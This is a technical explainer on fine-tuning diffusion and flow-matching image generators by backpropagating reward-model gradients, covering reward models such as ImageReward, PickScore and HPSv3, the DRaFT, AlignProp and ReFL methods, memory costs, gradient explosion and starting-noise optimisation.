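# Fine-tuning image generators by backpropagating the gradient of a reward model

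## How image generators sample, and what a reward model scores

Reward fine-tuning is a second stage of training for an image generator. In the first stage, a text-to-image model learns to imitate a very large collection of captioned pictures, including dull and badly framed ones. Many of these pictures come from the web. In the second stage, developers adjust the model's weights so that its images score higher on some measure of what people want. The measure usually comes from a reward model, a network that scores an image, usually together with its prompt. The score is meant to predict human preference. Many reward models are differentiable, so a developer can compute how the score would change with each pixel. The generator is differentiable too, so the developer can also compute how the score would change with each of the generator's weights. Updating the weights with the resulting gradient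 is called direct reward backpropagation.

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the score by working backwards through the reward model, then usually through a decoder, and finally through the chain of denoising steps.

### Noising, denoising and the sampling chain

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Training takes a clean image x_0 and an array ε of the same shape, full of independent Gaussian random numbers, and mixes the two:

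x_i = α_i x_0 + σ_i ε

The index i gives the noise level. At i = 0 the mixture is the clean image (α_0 = 1, σ_0 = 0), and by i = N almost nothing of the image remains. The network receives x_i, the noise level and the caption c, and predicts the noise in the mixture. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise the squared error between this prediction, ε_θ(x_i, c), and the actual noise. Many different clean images could have produced the same noisy one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average over all of them.

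Generation runs the other way. The sampler draws pure noise x_N and applies the network again and again, removing some noise each time, until it arrives at x_0. The sequence x_N, x_{N−1}, …, x_0 is the sampling chain. One widely used rule for a single step is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), which has two lines:

x̂_0 = (x_i − σ_i ε_θ(x_i, c)) / α_i

x_{i−1} = α_{i−1} x̂_0 + σ_{i−1} ε_θ(x_i, c)

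The first line solves the mixing equation for the clean image, using the predicted noise in place of the true noise. The second line mixes this estimate with the same predicted noise at the next lower noise level. No step adds new randomness, so the finished image depends only on x_N, the prompt and the weights.

A flow-matching model is a close relative of the diffusion model. It mixes image and noise along a straight line, (1 − t) x_0 + t ε, with t running from 0 (image) to 1 (noise), and it predicts the velocity along that line, which is ε − x_0. The sampler follows the predicted velocity v backwards from noise to image. If t_i is the time at step i and h_i = t_i − t_{i−1} is the size of the step, one step of Euler's method is

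x_{i−1} = x_i − h_i v(x_i)

where v also depends on θ, the prompt and the time. The minus sign is there because the velocity points towards the noise.

Lai and colleagues show that the two rules are the same for a network that predicts velocity. The clean image implied by v is x_i − t_i v, the implied noise is x_i + (1 − t_i) v, and mixing these at time t_{i−1} gives x_i − h_i v. Results about the gradient of one kind of chain therefore mostly apply to the other. Both rules hold the network's prediction constant over each step, so long steps drift away from the path that the network defines. Short steps drift less, but they require more network calls and lengthen the chain that the gradient has to pass through.

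### The one-step estimate

The quantity x̂_0 in the first line of DDIM is a one-step estimate of the finished image, made from a partly denoised one. For a flow-matching model, the estimate is x_i − t_i v(x_i), which is one Euler step from t_i to t = 0. A reward model can score this estimate long before the chain ends.

The score of a one-step estimate is more informative later in the chain. Early on, the estimate is close to an average of very many possible images, so it is blurry. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) tracked this score along a 40-step chain for one prompt and several starting noises. Up to about step 15, every estimate scored low. Between steps 15 and 30 the better images began to stand out, and only after step 30 could the scores generally separate good final images from bad ones. The step numbers are rough because they come from one prompt and one reward model,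 but the pattern is what the averaging argument predicts. The same observation led to ReFL, the training method published with ImageReward. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) raise the related concern that, at high noise levels, sampling methods scoring one-step estimates give the scorer blurry images unlike anything in its training data.

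### Prompt guidance and the decoder

Samplers rarely use the network's output as it stands. They strengthen the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance, which needs two predictions at each step, one with the prompt c and one with an empty prompt ∅:

(1 + w) ε_θ(x_i, c) − w ε_θ(x_i, ∅)

The formula pushes the prediction made with the prompt further in the direction the prompt had already moved it. The network can make predictions with and without a prompt because its developers blank out the caption at random during training, typically for a tenth of the examples. Guidance tends to make images match the prompt more closely and vary less. People often like the result. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) found that users of an image-generation app usually preferred images made at a guidance scale of 9 to images made at 3.

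Guidance doubles the number of network calls per step, and differentiating through the sampler requires passing the gradient back through both calls. Clark and colleagues write the guidance weight as w, while Lai and colleagues use ω = 1 + w, so a weight of 7.5 under the first convention is 8.5 under the second.

Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, run the sampling chain on a latent, an array that encodes the image more compactly than pixels do. A separate decoder network then turns the finished latent into pixels. Because reward models score pixels, the reward gradient for Stable Diffusion 1.4 passes through the decoder before it reaches the last sampling step, as Clark and colleagues note. Here, x_0 stands for either the finished image or its latent, and r(x_0, c) stands for the score of the resulting image, with any decoding included in r.

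### Training a reward model from pairs of images

Most reward models learn from comparisons. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took real users' prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and generated images, with four to nine images per prompt. Annotators rated each image for its match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images for each prompt by preference. A ranking of k images gives up to k(k − 1)/2 pairs, each with a preferred image x_w and a rejected image x_l. The valid annotations covered 8,878 prompts and yielded 136,892 pairs.

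Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss over these pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns the difference between two images' scores into the probability that a person prefers the first image, an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred image scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training pushes the scores of preferred images up and those of rejected images down, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

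This loss depends only on score differences between images for the same prompt, so adding a quantity that depends on the prompt alone to the score would not change the loss. A higher score for a picture of a castle than for one of a dog is therefore weak evidence that the castle picture is better. This does not affect fine-tuning by gradient, because a term that ignores the image has no gradient with respect to the image. The scale of the scores also varies a great deal between reward models. In benchmarks run by each model's developers, ImageReward gave six generators average scores from −1.24 to 0.26 on user prompts, while HPSv2, a later scorer, gave twenty generators averages between about 23 and 28. A learning rate or loss weight that suits one reward model may therefore not suit another.

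ImageReward starts from BLIP, a pretrained network for images and text, and adds a small network that outputs the score. Xu and colleagues report that the model overfitted quickly, so they froze some of the layers to limit this. On a test set of 466 prompts and 6,399 comparisons, its scores matched the human choice 65.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% for BLIP without the preference training and 50% for random guessing.

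That 65.1% is about what a second annotator would achieve, since two of the annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. A scorer can do better by learning from many people, because it can then approximate the majority view, which matches a random annotator more often than another random annotator does. If annotators judge independently, an agreement rate of 65.3% between two people implies that a perfect predictor of the majority would match one annotator at most about 78% of the time. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, measured both kinds of agreement on a different test set, where two people agreed on 78.1% of pairs and one person agreed with the averaged ranking on 85.0%.

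People also disagree more about some pairs of images than others. Wu and colleagues found 93% agreement when people compared images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 with those from the much weaker GLIDE, but only 62% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 against CogView2. Because people agree less when the difference in quality is small, a reward model trained on their choices gets a noisier signal about small differences than about large ones.

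### The reward models in common use

Several of the scorers derive from CLIP, a network that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space, placing each image close to captions that fit it.

The LAION aesthetic predictor (Schuhmann, 2022, *LAION-Aesthetics*) is a linear function of an image's CLIP vector. It predicts how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. It doesn't take the prompt as input, so an image doesn't score lower for being off-topic.

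PickScore is the scaled inner product of CLIP's text and image vectors after fine-tuning on 583,747 choices by users of a public web app. On a 500-example test set, with half a point for ties, it reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain et al. call this superhuman, with the fair qualification that the experts were their own friends and colleagues, who did not know what the person who wrote the prompt had in mind.

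HPSv2 has the same form as PickScore and was trained on 798,090 choices by paid annotators. Wu and colleagues report 83.3% accuracy on their own test set. Both models are fine-tuned from the same CLIP network, OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, so they may well misjudge the same images. When a generator is trained on one of them, a rise in the other's score is therefore weaker confirmation of improvement than a rise in an unrelated scorer's.

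*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. It fine-tunes the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on 1.17 million comparisons, which include real photographs as well as generated images, to output a mean and an uncertainty instead of a single score. Most of the improvement came from the larger network. Accuracy on the paper's new test set was 63.5% with CLIP as the starting point and 76.3% with Qwen2-VL and the ordinary pairwise loss. Modelling the uncertainty raised it to 76.9%.

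Ma and colleagues also compared the scorers on four test sets. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the scorer picked the image people preferred.

| Scorer | HPSv3 test set | HPSv2 test set | Pick-a-Pic test set | ImageReward test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
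| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |

PickScore and HPSv2 each beat the older scorers on the test set drawn from their own data, so each has partly learned the taste of one group of people and the look of one set of generators. In the second row, which shows the HPSv2 test set, the aesthetic predictor beats ImageReward even though only ImageReward receives the prompt. A scorer can evidently predict preferences fairly well from how attractive a picture is.

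Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, tested how well scorers judge whether a caption matches an image. They gave each scorer the same image with a correct and an incorrect caption, so that attractiveness could not help. On two tests of spatial relations, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all scored between 48.9% and 52.0%, which is about chance. The same three scored 82% to 96% when the incorrect caption mentioned an object that was absent from the image. HPSv3 reached 79% and 86% on the spatial tests but only 63% on one of two counting tests. A generator trained on the three older scorers should therefore get almost no useful signal about spatial relations, such as whether a cup is to the left of a plate.

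Su and colleagues also found that preference training made HPSv3 worse at reading images, with a score 16.6 points below its base model's on a test of composition. The size of the gap is uncertain because they used Qwen2.5-VL as the base model, whereas the HPSv3 paper lists the earlier Qwen2-VL. The decline itself is more certain, because a reward model they trained from a smaller network also became worse at reading images.

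These accuracies measure how well a scorer ranks existing images. Direct reward backpropagation instead follows the gradient of the score at a given image to images that no annotator has judged. High accuracy on pairs is good evidence that a reward model can choose among samples, but much weaker evidence that its gradient points towards better images.

### The training objective and the chain rule

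The quantity to maximise is the expected reward of sampled images:

J(θ) = E[ r(x_0(θ, c, x_N), c) ]

The expectation is over prompts c from a training set and Gaussian starting noise x_N, and x_0(θ, c, x_N) is the image the sampling chain produces from them. With a deterministic sampler, these two draws are the only randomness, and neither depends on θ. The gradient of the average reward is therefore the average of the gradients of the individual images' rewards, which a developer can estimate from a batch of prompts and noise samples. The formula has no term for staying close to the original model, for variety, or for anything else the score leaves out.

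Backpropagation computes the gradient for one image by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. Suppose a toy generator has one pixel and one weight, θ, and takes one Euler step, x_0 = x_1 − h v, with velocity v = θ x_1. With starting value x_1 = 2, step size h = 0.5 and θ = 1, it produces x_0 = 1. Let the reward be r = −(x_0 − 3)², which is highest when the pixel equals 3 and is −4 here. The backward pass first computes the derivative of the reward with respect to the pixel, −2(x_0 − 3) = 4, and then the derivative of the pixel with respect to the weight, −h x_1 = −1. Their product is −4, so decreasing θ should increase the reward. Lowering θ to 0.9 moves the pixel to 1.1 and the reward to −3.61, a gain of 0.39, close to the 0.4 that the gradient predicts.

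A real generator has billions of weights and dozens of steps, but the procedure is the same. Backpropagation starts at the score and goes through the reward model to the pixels, through the decoder to the latent, and then through the sampling steps from last to first. Every step uses the same weights θ, so the gradient with respect to θ is a sum of one term per step. Because the score is a single number, one backward pass gives its derivative with respect to every weight.

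Direct reward backpropagation is one of three ways to train a generator with a reward model. Reweighting or filtering fine-tunes the generator on sampled images, giving more weight to those with high scores or discarding those with low scores. Policy gradients, which come from reinforcement learning, make high-scoring samples more likely and need only the value of the reward. Direct reward backpropagation also uses the reward's gradient, and passes it back through all or part of the sampling chain.

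## Backpropagating through the whole sampling chain

In a chain of several steps, the weights affect the finished image in two ways. They set the velocity the network predicts for a given x_i, and they influence which x_i the network receives, because the earlier steps used the same weights. The full gradient accounts for both effects. Two groups computed it for Stable Diffusion in 2023, both with about 50 sampling steps. Clark and colleagues named their method DRaFT, for direct reward fine-tuning, and Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, named theirs AlignProp.

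### The gradient as a sum over steps

Differentiating one Euler step, x_{i−1} = x_i − h_i v(x_i), with respect to the weights gives

∂x_{i−1}/∂θ = D_i ∂x_i/∂θ − h_i ∂v(x_i)/∂θ, where D_i = I − h_i ∂v(x_i)/∂x_i

Here ∂v(x_i)/∂θ is the derivative with x_i held fixed, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix ∂v(x_i)/∂x_i is a Jacobian, which contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every input number. D_i is also a Jacobian and describes how a small change in x_i affects x_{i−1}.

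The starting noise does not depend on the weights, so ∂x_N/∂θ = 0. Substituting each step into the next one then gives

∂x_0/∂θ = − Σ D_1 D_2 … D_{i−1} h_i ∂v(x_i)/∂θ

with the sum running from i = 1 to N. Multiplying by ∂r/∂x_0 gives the gradient of the reward. The last sampling step (i = 1) has no D factors in front of it, while the first (i = N) has N − 1 of them. The product D_1 … D_{i−1} is the Jacobian of the rest of the chain, so it measures how much the finished image would change if x_i changed slightly. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) writes the gradient in the same form. A DDIM chain has the same structure, with D_i = (α_{i−1}/α_i) I + (σ_{i−1} − α_{i−1}σ_i/α_i) ∂ε_θ(x_i)/∂x_i.

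Backpropagation never builds these matrices. A Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers, so a single Jacobian would have about 268 million entries. The backward pass instead carries one array, g_i, which is the gradient of the reward with respect to x_i and has the same shape as x_i. It starts with g_0 = ∂r/∂x_0 and does two things at each step:

- it adds −h_i (∂v(x_i)/∂θ)ᵀ g_{i−1} to the gradient for the weights
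- it computes g_i = D_iᵀ g_{i−1} and passes this to the step before

### A two-step example

Take a generator with one pixel and one weight, with v(x) = θx, θ = 0.5 and two steps of size 0.5. Starting from x_2 = 2, the chain goes to x_1 = 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and then to x_0 = 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.125. The derivative of x_0 with respect to θ has three parts:

- the last step contributes −h x_1 = −0.75
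- the first step contributes −h x_2 = −1.0
- the nested part contributes (−hθ)(−h x_2) = (−0.25)(−1.0) = +0.25

The three parts add up to −1.5. One of them, the nested gradient, runs from one step through the input of a later one. It arises because a higher θ lowers x_1, and the last step subtracts less when x_1 is lower. *LeapAlign* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the gradient of a two-step chain into the same three parts.

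Let the reward be r = −(x_0 − 1)². Its derivative with respect to x_0 is −0.25, so the gradient with respect to θ is −0.25 × −1.5 = 0.375, and raising θ should raise the reward. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.51 increases the reward by 0.0035, close to the predicted 0.00375. Raising it to 0.6 increases the reward by only 0.015, instead of the predicted 0.0375, because x_0 overshoots the target of 1. The gradient is exact at the current weights, but how large a step a developer can safely take depends on how sharply the image responds to the weights.

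With more steps, the nested terms soon outnumber the direct ones. Each D_i has two terms, so multiplying out the products for N steps gives 2^N − 1 terms, which is 3 for two steps and about 10^15 for fifty. Only N of these are direct contributions, like the first two in the example, and the rest are nested. Backpropagation computes their sum with one backward pass per step, but any method that drops the nested gradient discards nearly all of the terms. The effect of dropping them depends on their size, which varies between models and images.

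Some samplers also add fresh noise at every step. The derivation still holds if the developer treats those noise arrays as fixed inputs, like x_N. Clark and colleagues got similar results with DDIM and with a noise-adding sampler, but Prabhudesai and colleagues got an average HPSv2 score of 29.7 with the noise-adding sampler and 33.0 with DDIM.

### Memory

The backward pass uses the inputs each layer received during sampling to compute how the reward depends on that layer's weights. Training software keeps these activations in GPU memory until the backward pass has used them. Ordinary diffusion training runs the network only once per example, while a sampling chain of N steps runs it N times before the backward pass can begin, so the activations from all N steps have to be in memory at once.

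Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion needs roughly 20 GB of memory for a single image. Prabhudesai and colleagues multiply this by 50 sampling steps to get a rough estimate of about 1 TB for the whole chain. This is probably too high, because part of the 20 GB holds the weights and the optimiser's records, and the chain needs only one copy of those. Even so, the chain would need far more memory than any single GPU has.

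Their first remedy is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes

Wx + BAx

instead of Wx. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and the inner dimension is 8, then A and B together have 16,000 entries, compared with a million in W. The added product is zero at the start, so training begins from the original model's behaviour. In AlignProp, LoRA reduces the number of trained weights from 800 million to 800,000, and the memory estimate falls to about 500 GB. A thousandfold cut in trained weights only halves the memory because most of it holds activations. The gradient still has to pass through the frozen layers to reach the LoRA matrices in earlier layers and earlier steps.

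In AlignProp's comparison, training LoRA matrices also gave a higher average HPSv2 score than training all the weights, 33.0 against 30.9. Clark and colleagues saved more memory by keeping the frozen weights in a 16-bit format and using 32 bits only for the LoRA weights. They left the text encoder and the image decoder unchanged because adding LoRA there brought no improvement in early tests.

The second remedy, gradient checkpointing, reduces memory use from about 500 GB to 15 GB. In Clark and colleagues' implementation, the software stores only the latent that enters each sampling step and discards the activations inside the network. The backward pass starts at the last step, where it reruns the network on the stored x_1, this time keeping the activations. It uses them to compute the gradient, then frees the memory before moving on to x_2. The GPU therefore holds the activations of only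 one step at a time, plus the stored latents, and fifty Stable Diffusion latents take up about 3 MB. In the programming library JAX, this requires one extra line of code.

Checkpointing recomputes each step's forward pass, so a 50-step chain needs 100 forward passes instead of 50, along with the same 50 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly one to two times as much computation as a forward pass, depending on how many weights are trainable, so checkpointing raises the total by a third to a half. A training step then takes three to four times as much computation as sampling an image. Prabhudesai and colleagues put this ratio at only two, probably because the final version of AlignProp passes the gradient back through a random number of steps, about 25 on average.

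An invertible sampler would not need to store even the latents, because it can reconstruct each x_i from x_{i−1}. One such sampler, EDICT, denoises two linked copies of the latent together. But the latents take up only a few megabytes, so this would save little memory, and Prabhudesai and colleagues found that EDICT took twice as long as checkpointing and reached a lower reward. *DITTO* (2024), which applies noise optimisation to music, reports that checkpointing an EDICT chain takes four times as many network calls as standard backpropagation, and using its invertibility instead takes six times as many.

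With a checkpoint at every step, the memory needed for full backpropagation hardly grows with the length of the chain. The remaining obstacles are the memory for one step of a very large network and the time for recomputation. Recent papers still say that full backpropagation needs too much memory, which is true without checkpointing. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) describes its memory use as prohibitive at scale, and Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, say that storing the activations of the whole chain is infeasible for modern models.

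The reward model and the decoder also take up memory, whatever the length of the chain. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts the weights of HPSv2 at 1.25 GB in 16-bit format, excluding activations. At the same precision, a seven-billion-parameter scorer such as HPSv3 needs about 14 GB for its weights. Video takes more memory because both networks have to process many frames. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), peak memory for a video generator rose from 56 GB to 75 GB when the gradient went back through four steps instead of one. At that rate, 50 steps would need more than 350 GB.

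If even one step leaves enough memory for only a few images, the developer can use gradient accumulation, processing a few images at a time and adding up their gradients before changing the weights. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recommends this for keeping the batch large. It doesn't reduce the memory that a single image needs.

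### Why the gradient explodes

Checkpointing changes how the software computes the gradient but leaves its value the same. If the products of Jacobians become very large or very small, the gradient can too. A gradient multiplied by 1.2 at every step is about 9,100 times larger after 50 steps, and one multiplied by 0.8 is about 70,000 times smaller.

For a flow-matching model, the one-step estimate shows where growth comes from. Since x̂_0 = x_i − t_i v(x_i), an Euler step moves x_i a fraction h_i/t_i of the way towards the estimate, and

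D_i = (1 − h_i/t_i) I + (h_i/t_i) ∂x̂_0/∂x_i

D_i is therefore a weighted average of the identity and the sensitivity of the one-step estimate. The gradient grows in directions where a small change in the noisy image produces a larger change in the estimate. Halfway through a 50-step chain, h_i/t_i is 0.04, so a sensitivity of 6 in some direction gives a growth factor of 0.96 + 0.24 = 1.2. Such sensitivities are plausible when the noisy image is still compatible with very different pictures, because a small change can then switch the estimate from one to another. Prompt guidance can raise the sensitivity further, because it multiplies the difference between the predictions made with and without the prompt.

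Wang and colleagues say that gradients can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of chained steps, which is right for a fixed step size. But dividing the same chain into more, shorter steps moves each D_i closer to the identity, and for a smooth velocity field their product approaches a limit. How much the gradient grows or shrinks therefore depends on how much of the path from noise to image it travels and how sensitive the image is along that path.

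Clark and colleagues measured the effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by passing the gradient back through the last K of the 50 steps, for various values of K. The gradient's norm, or length, increased with K. For K above 30, the gradient was nearly orthogonal to the one from the last step alone.

The near-orthogonality of the full and last-step gradients is hard to interpret on its own. The full gradient may contain useful information about the early steps that the last-step gradient lacks, or it may be dominated by a few directions in which the Jacobian products are huge. Unrelated vectors with many entries are almost always nearly orthogonal, so the angle fits both explanations.

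Clark and colleagues also tested gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit and leaves its direction unchanged. They trained on PickScore with seven limits between 0.001 and 1,000. When they used the gradient of the full chain, the smallest limit improved training substantially and the largest impeded it. The limit made almost no difference when they used the gradient of only the last step.

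The optimiser probably explains this result. Clark and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor changes very little. A tight limit on the gradient norm helps when norms vary widely from batch to batch, because it stops a few enormous gradients from dominating the running averages. The result therefore suggests that full-chain gradients are erratic as well as large. Logging the gradient norm and trying limits far below the customary 1.0 is worthwhile when backpropagating through the whole chain.

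Clipping only partly solved the problem. Software usually clips the gradient after averaging it over a batch, so one image with an exploding gradient still determines the direction of that batch's update. And where the image responds very sharply to the weights, even the exact gradient reliably predicts the effect of only very small updates, as the jump to θ = 0.6 in the example showed.

With the full gradient, 10,000 training steps on HPSv2 raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's average score from 27.0 to 30.3, above the seven other untuned generators in the comparison. Versions that backpropagate through only the last few sampling steps scored higher still.

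When Prabhudesai and colleagues used the gradient of the whole chain, their model collapsed within two epochs and produced the same image for every prompt. This is an extreme case of reward exploitation, since a single image can score well without depicting what the prompts ask for. It is unclear why full backpropagation was slow in the DRaFT experiments but led to collapse almost at once in their AlignProp runs. Part of the reason may be that the AlignProp runs used a learning rate of 0.001, which is 2.5 to 5 times the DRaFT rates, but neither group tested the other's settings. The collapse does show that an unstable gradient can still be very effective at raising the score.

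### Generators that need only one to four steps

The difficulties with memory and Jacobian products come from the length of the chain, so they largely disappear for generators that make an image in one to four steps. *FewStepRL* (2026) gives 32 or 64 steps as typical for ordinary flow-matching models and describes several ways to train a generator that needs fewer. Progressive distillation trains a student network to match two of its teacher's steps with one of its own, and each repetition halves the number of steps. Shortcut models receive the step size as an input and learn to take large steps directly.

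For a one-step generator, the sum over steps has a single term and no D factors, so computing the weight gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in ordinary training. With four steps, no term has more than three D factors, and all the activations may fit in memory without checkpointing. The developer can therefore use the full gradient.

*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) backpropagates the reward gradient through a one-step generator that builds images from discrete tokens, small image pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A gradient can't pass through the choice of a token, so the method feeds the decoder a blend of token embeddings that varies smoothly with the network's outputs. End-to-end training then maximises a weighted sum of rewards such as CLIP score and ImageReward.

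A few-step generator can still learn to exploit the reward model, because the full gradient follows the reward model's errors as readily as its useful signal. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* (2026) notes that Reward-Instruct, which trains a few-step generator only to maximise a reward, depends heavily on how much the reward function captures. The paper's own method keeps the distillation loss during reward training, so the generator also has to keep matching its teacher.

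Sampling an ordinary 50-step model in four steps during training is not a substitute. Liang and colleagues point out that the images come out noisy or blurry, which makes the reward model's scores unreliable. They also consider few-step generators a less important target, because these produce lower-quality images than multi-step models and match prompts less closely.

That gap has become small on prompt matching. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) lists scores on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image has the objects, counts, colours and positions in the prompt. The few-step model SANA-Sprint scores 0.67 and takes 0.2 seconds per image. The multi-step FLUX.1-dev, which has twenty times as many parameters, scores 0.68 and takes 23 seconds. GenEval does not measure how good an image looks, so Liang and colleagues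 may still be right about quality.

### Optimising the starting noise

The backward pass through the whole chain also produces g_N, the gradient of the reward with respect to the starting noise. In the two-step example, ∂x_0/∂x_2 is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so g_2 = −0.25 × 0.5625 ≈ −0.14, and lowering x_2 would raise the reward. A developer can therefore keep the weights fixed and adjust the starting noise to raise the reward for a single image.

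*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) introduced DOODL (direct optimisation of diffusion latents), which samples an image, scores it, passes the gradient back to x_N, adjusts x_N and repeats. Clark and colleagues ran it as a baseline with 20 adjustments per image. After each adjustment they rescaled x_N to the normal length of Gaussian noise, because noise with this many entries almost always has nearly that length and the generator was trained on little else.

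Generation took about 60 times as long as ordinary sampling, which is consistent with 20 rounds that each need, with checkpointing, about as much computation as three sampling runs. Fine-tuning the weights takes more computation at first, but afterwards every image takes the normal time. Noise optimisation makes sense for a few important images, or for a reward that the developer will use only once. It also can't damage the generator, although the noise it finds can still exploit the reward model.

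*Noise Hypernetworks* (2025) introduces HyperNoise, which uses the reward's gradient to train a network that modifies the starting noise of a frozen generator. The search for good noise therefore happens once, during training. With a few-step generator, the gradient passes through only a few steps to reach the noise.

Kim and colleagues train a similar network, LeNO, without the reward's gradient. The network predicts a correction to a given starting noise. During training, they sample several random variations of this correction, generate an image from each and score the images. A policy gradient then makes the variations with above-average scores more likely. A penalty on the size of the correction keeps the noise close to the Gaussian distribution that the generator normally starts from. The best correction depends on the starting noise, and a version of the network that did not receive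 that noise as input soon stopped improving.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods on SDXL-Turbo, used as a one-step generator. They trained a separate network for each reward, so each column shows the score the method was optimising.

| Method | Network evaluations per image | Aesthetic score | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Turbo, unchanged | 1 | 5.339 | 21.932 | 0.761 |
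| HyperNoise | 2 | 5.382 | 21.951 | 0.939 |
| LeNO | 2 | 5.460 | 22.715 | 1.019 |
| Best of 800 images | 800 | 5.714 | 22.993 | 1.201 |
| ψ-Sampler, a search using reward gradients | 800 | 5.945 | 23.182 | 1.421 |
| LeNO, best of 50 images | 100 | 5.952 | 23.191 | 1.444 |

With one correction, LeNO achieves between a third and three quarters of the gain from picking the best of 800 images. When combined with picking the best of 50 images, it slightly outperforms the strongest search with an eighth of the computation.

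HyperNoise barely moved PickScore, possibly because the baseline was poorly tuned for that reward, so the table is not good evidence that reward gradients are of little use here. In a second test, Kim and colleagues trained both networks for SANA-Sprint on a mixture of four rewards and evaluated them on GenEval, which neither had trained on. HyperNoise raised the score from 0.67 to 0.71, and LeNO raised it to 0.70.

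## Stopping the gradient after the last few steps

Truncation drops the terms for the early sampling steps, which contain long products of Jacobians, from the full gradient. The developer runs the sampling chain as usual but applies a stop-gradient to x_K, so the backward pass ends there and the sum over steps runs from i = 1 to K instead of N.

Truncation leaves the remaining terms unchanged, because the product in front of each one involves only later sampling steps. *Reward Score Matching* points out that the steps before the last K get no signal from the reward. In the two-step example, K = 1 keeps only the last step's −0.75 out of a total of −1.5. The truncated derivative has the right sign there, but this isn't guaranteed in general. A larger batch doesn't correct the error, because the same terms are missing for every image.

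Backpropagating through only the last K of N sampling steps greatly reduces the memory and compute that training needs. The first N − K steps can run without storing any activations. With K = 1, the GPU holds the activations of a single step, so the developer doesn't need gradient checkpointing. If N = 50, an update then takes 50 forward passes and one backward pass, which is only slightly more compute than sampling an image.

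### Where each method stops the gradient

Clark and colleagues describe ReFL and their own methods as versions of one algorithm. In words, one update goes as follows:

1. Draw a prompt and starting noise x_N, and choose the step k at which the gradient will stop.
2. Denoise from x_N to x_k, then apply a stop-gradient to x_k.
3. Denoise from x_k to the finished image x_0. ReFL instead jumps from x_k straight to the one-step estimate.
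4. Score the result and compute the gradient g of the score with respect to the weights.
5. For DRaFT-LV only, add noise to the finished image, denoise it again, score it and add the new gradient to g. Repeat this n times.
6. Update the weights with g.

Full backpropagation sets k to N, DRaFT-K sets it to K, and DRaFT-LV sets it to 1. ReFL draws k at random from the last m steps.

Step 6 is printed as θ ← θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Since g is the gradient of the reward, this update would lower the reward. Maximising the reward requires θ ← θ + ηg. Most training software minimises a loss, so in practice the developer sets the loss to −r and leaves the optimiser unchanged.

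In ReFL, Xu and colleagues use a 40-step chain and draw k from 1 to 10. The sampler runs to x_k without tracking gradients. The network then makes one more prediction with gradients, and the reward model scores the resulting one-step estimate of the final image. The gradient always passes through one network call, but the noise level of that call varies. Because sampling stops early, an update takes 35.5 network calls on average instead of 40.

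The score enters ReFL's loss as λφ(r), with λ = 0.001 and φ listed as ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This has the same sign problem as the DRaFT algorithm, because ReLU(r) grows with the score, so minimising it would make images worse. ReLU(m − r) would instead fall as the score rises towards some target m, and would give no gradient for images that have already passed the target. ReFL alternates the reward updates with ordinary denoising training, which limits overfitting to the reward model.

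DRaFT-K always runs the sampler to the end of the chain, so the reward model scores only finished images. The developer chooses only one number, K. With K = 1, the method is the same as ReFL with k fixed at 1, because the last DDIM step returns the one-step estimate.

**DRaFT-LV** (low variance) starts from the gradient of DRaFT-1 and then reuses the finished image. It applies a stop-gradient to x_0 and mixes x_0 with fresh noise at the level of the last step to get a new x_1. It then denoises x_1 in one step, scores the result and backpropagates through that step. Each repetition needs one more forward and backward pass through the generator and the reward model, but no new sampling chain. Clark and colleagues report that training with n = 2 was about twice as efficient as with DRaFT-1, for about 10% more computation. They sum the gradients in their paper and describe averaging them in their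 slides, but the choice hardly matters with AdamW because it rescales the updates.

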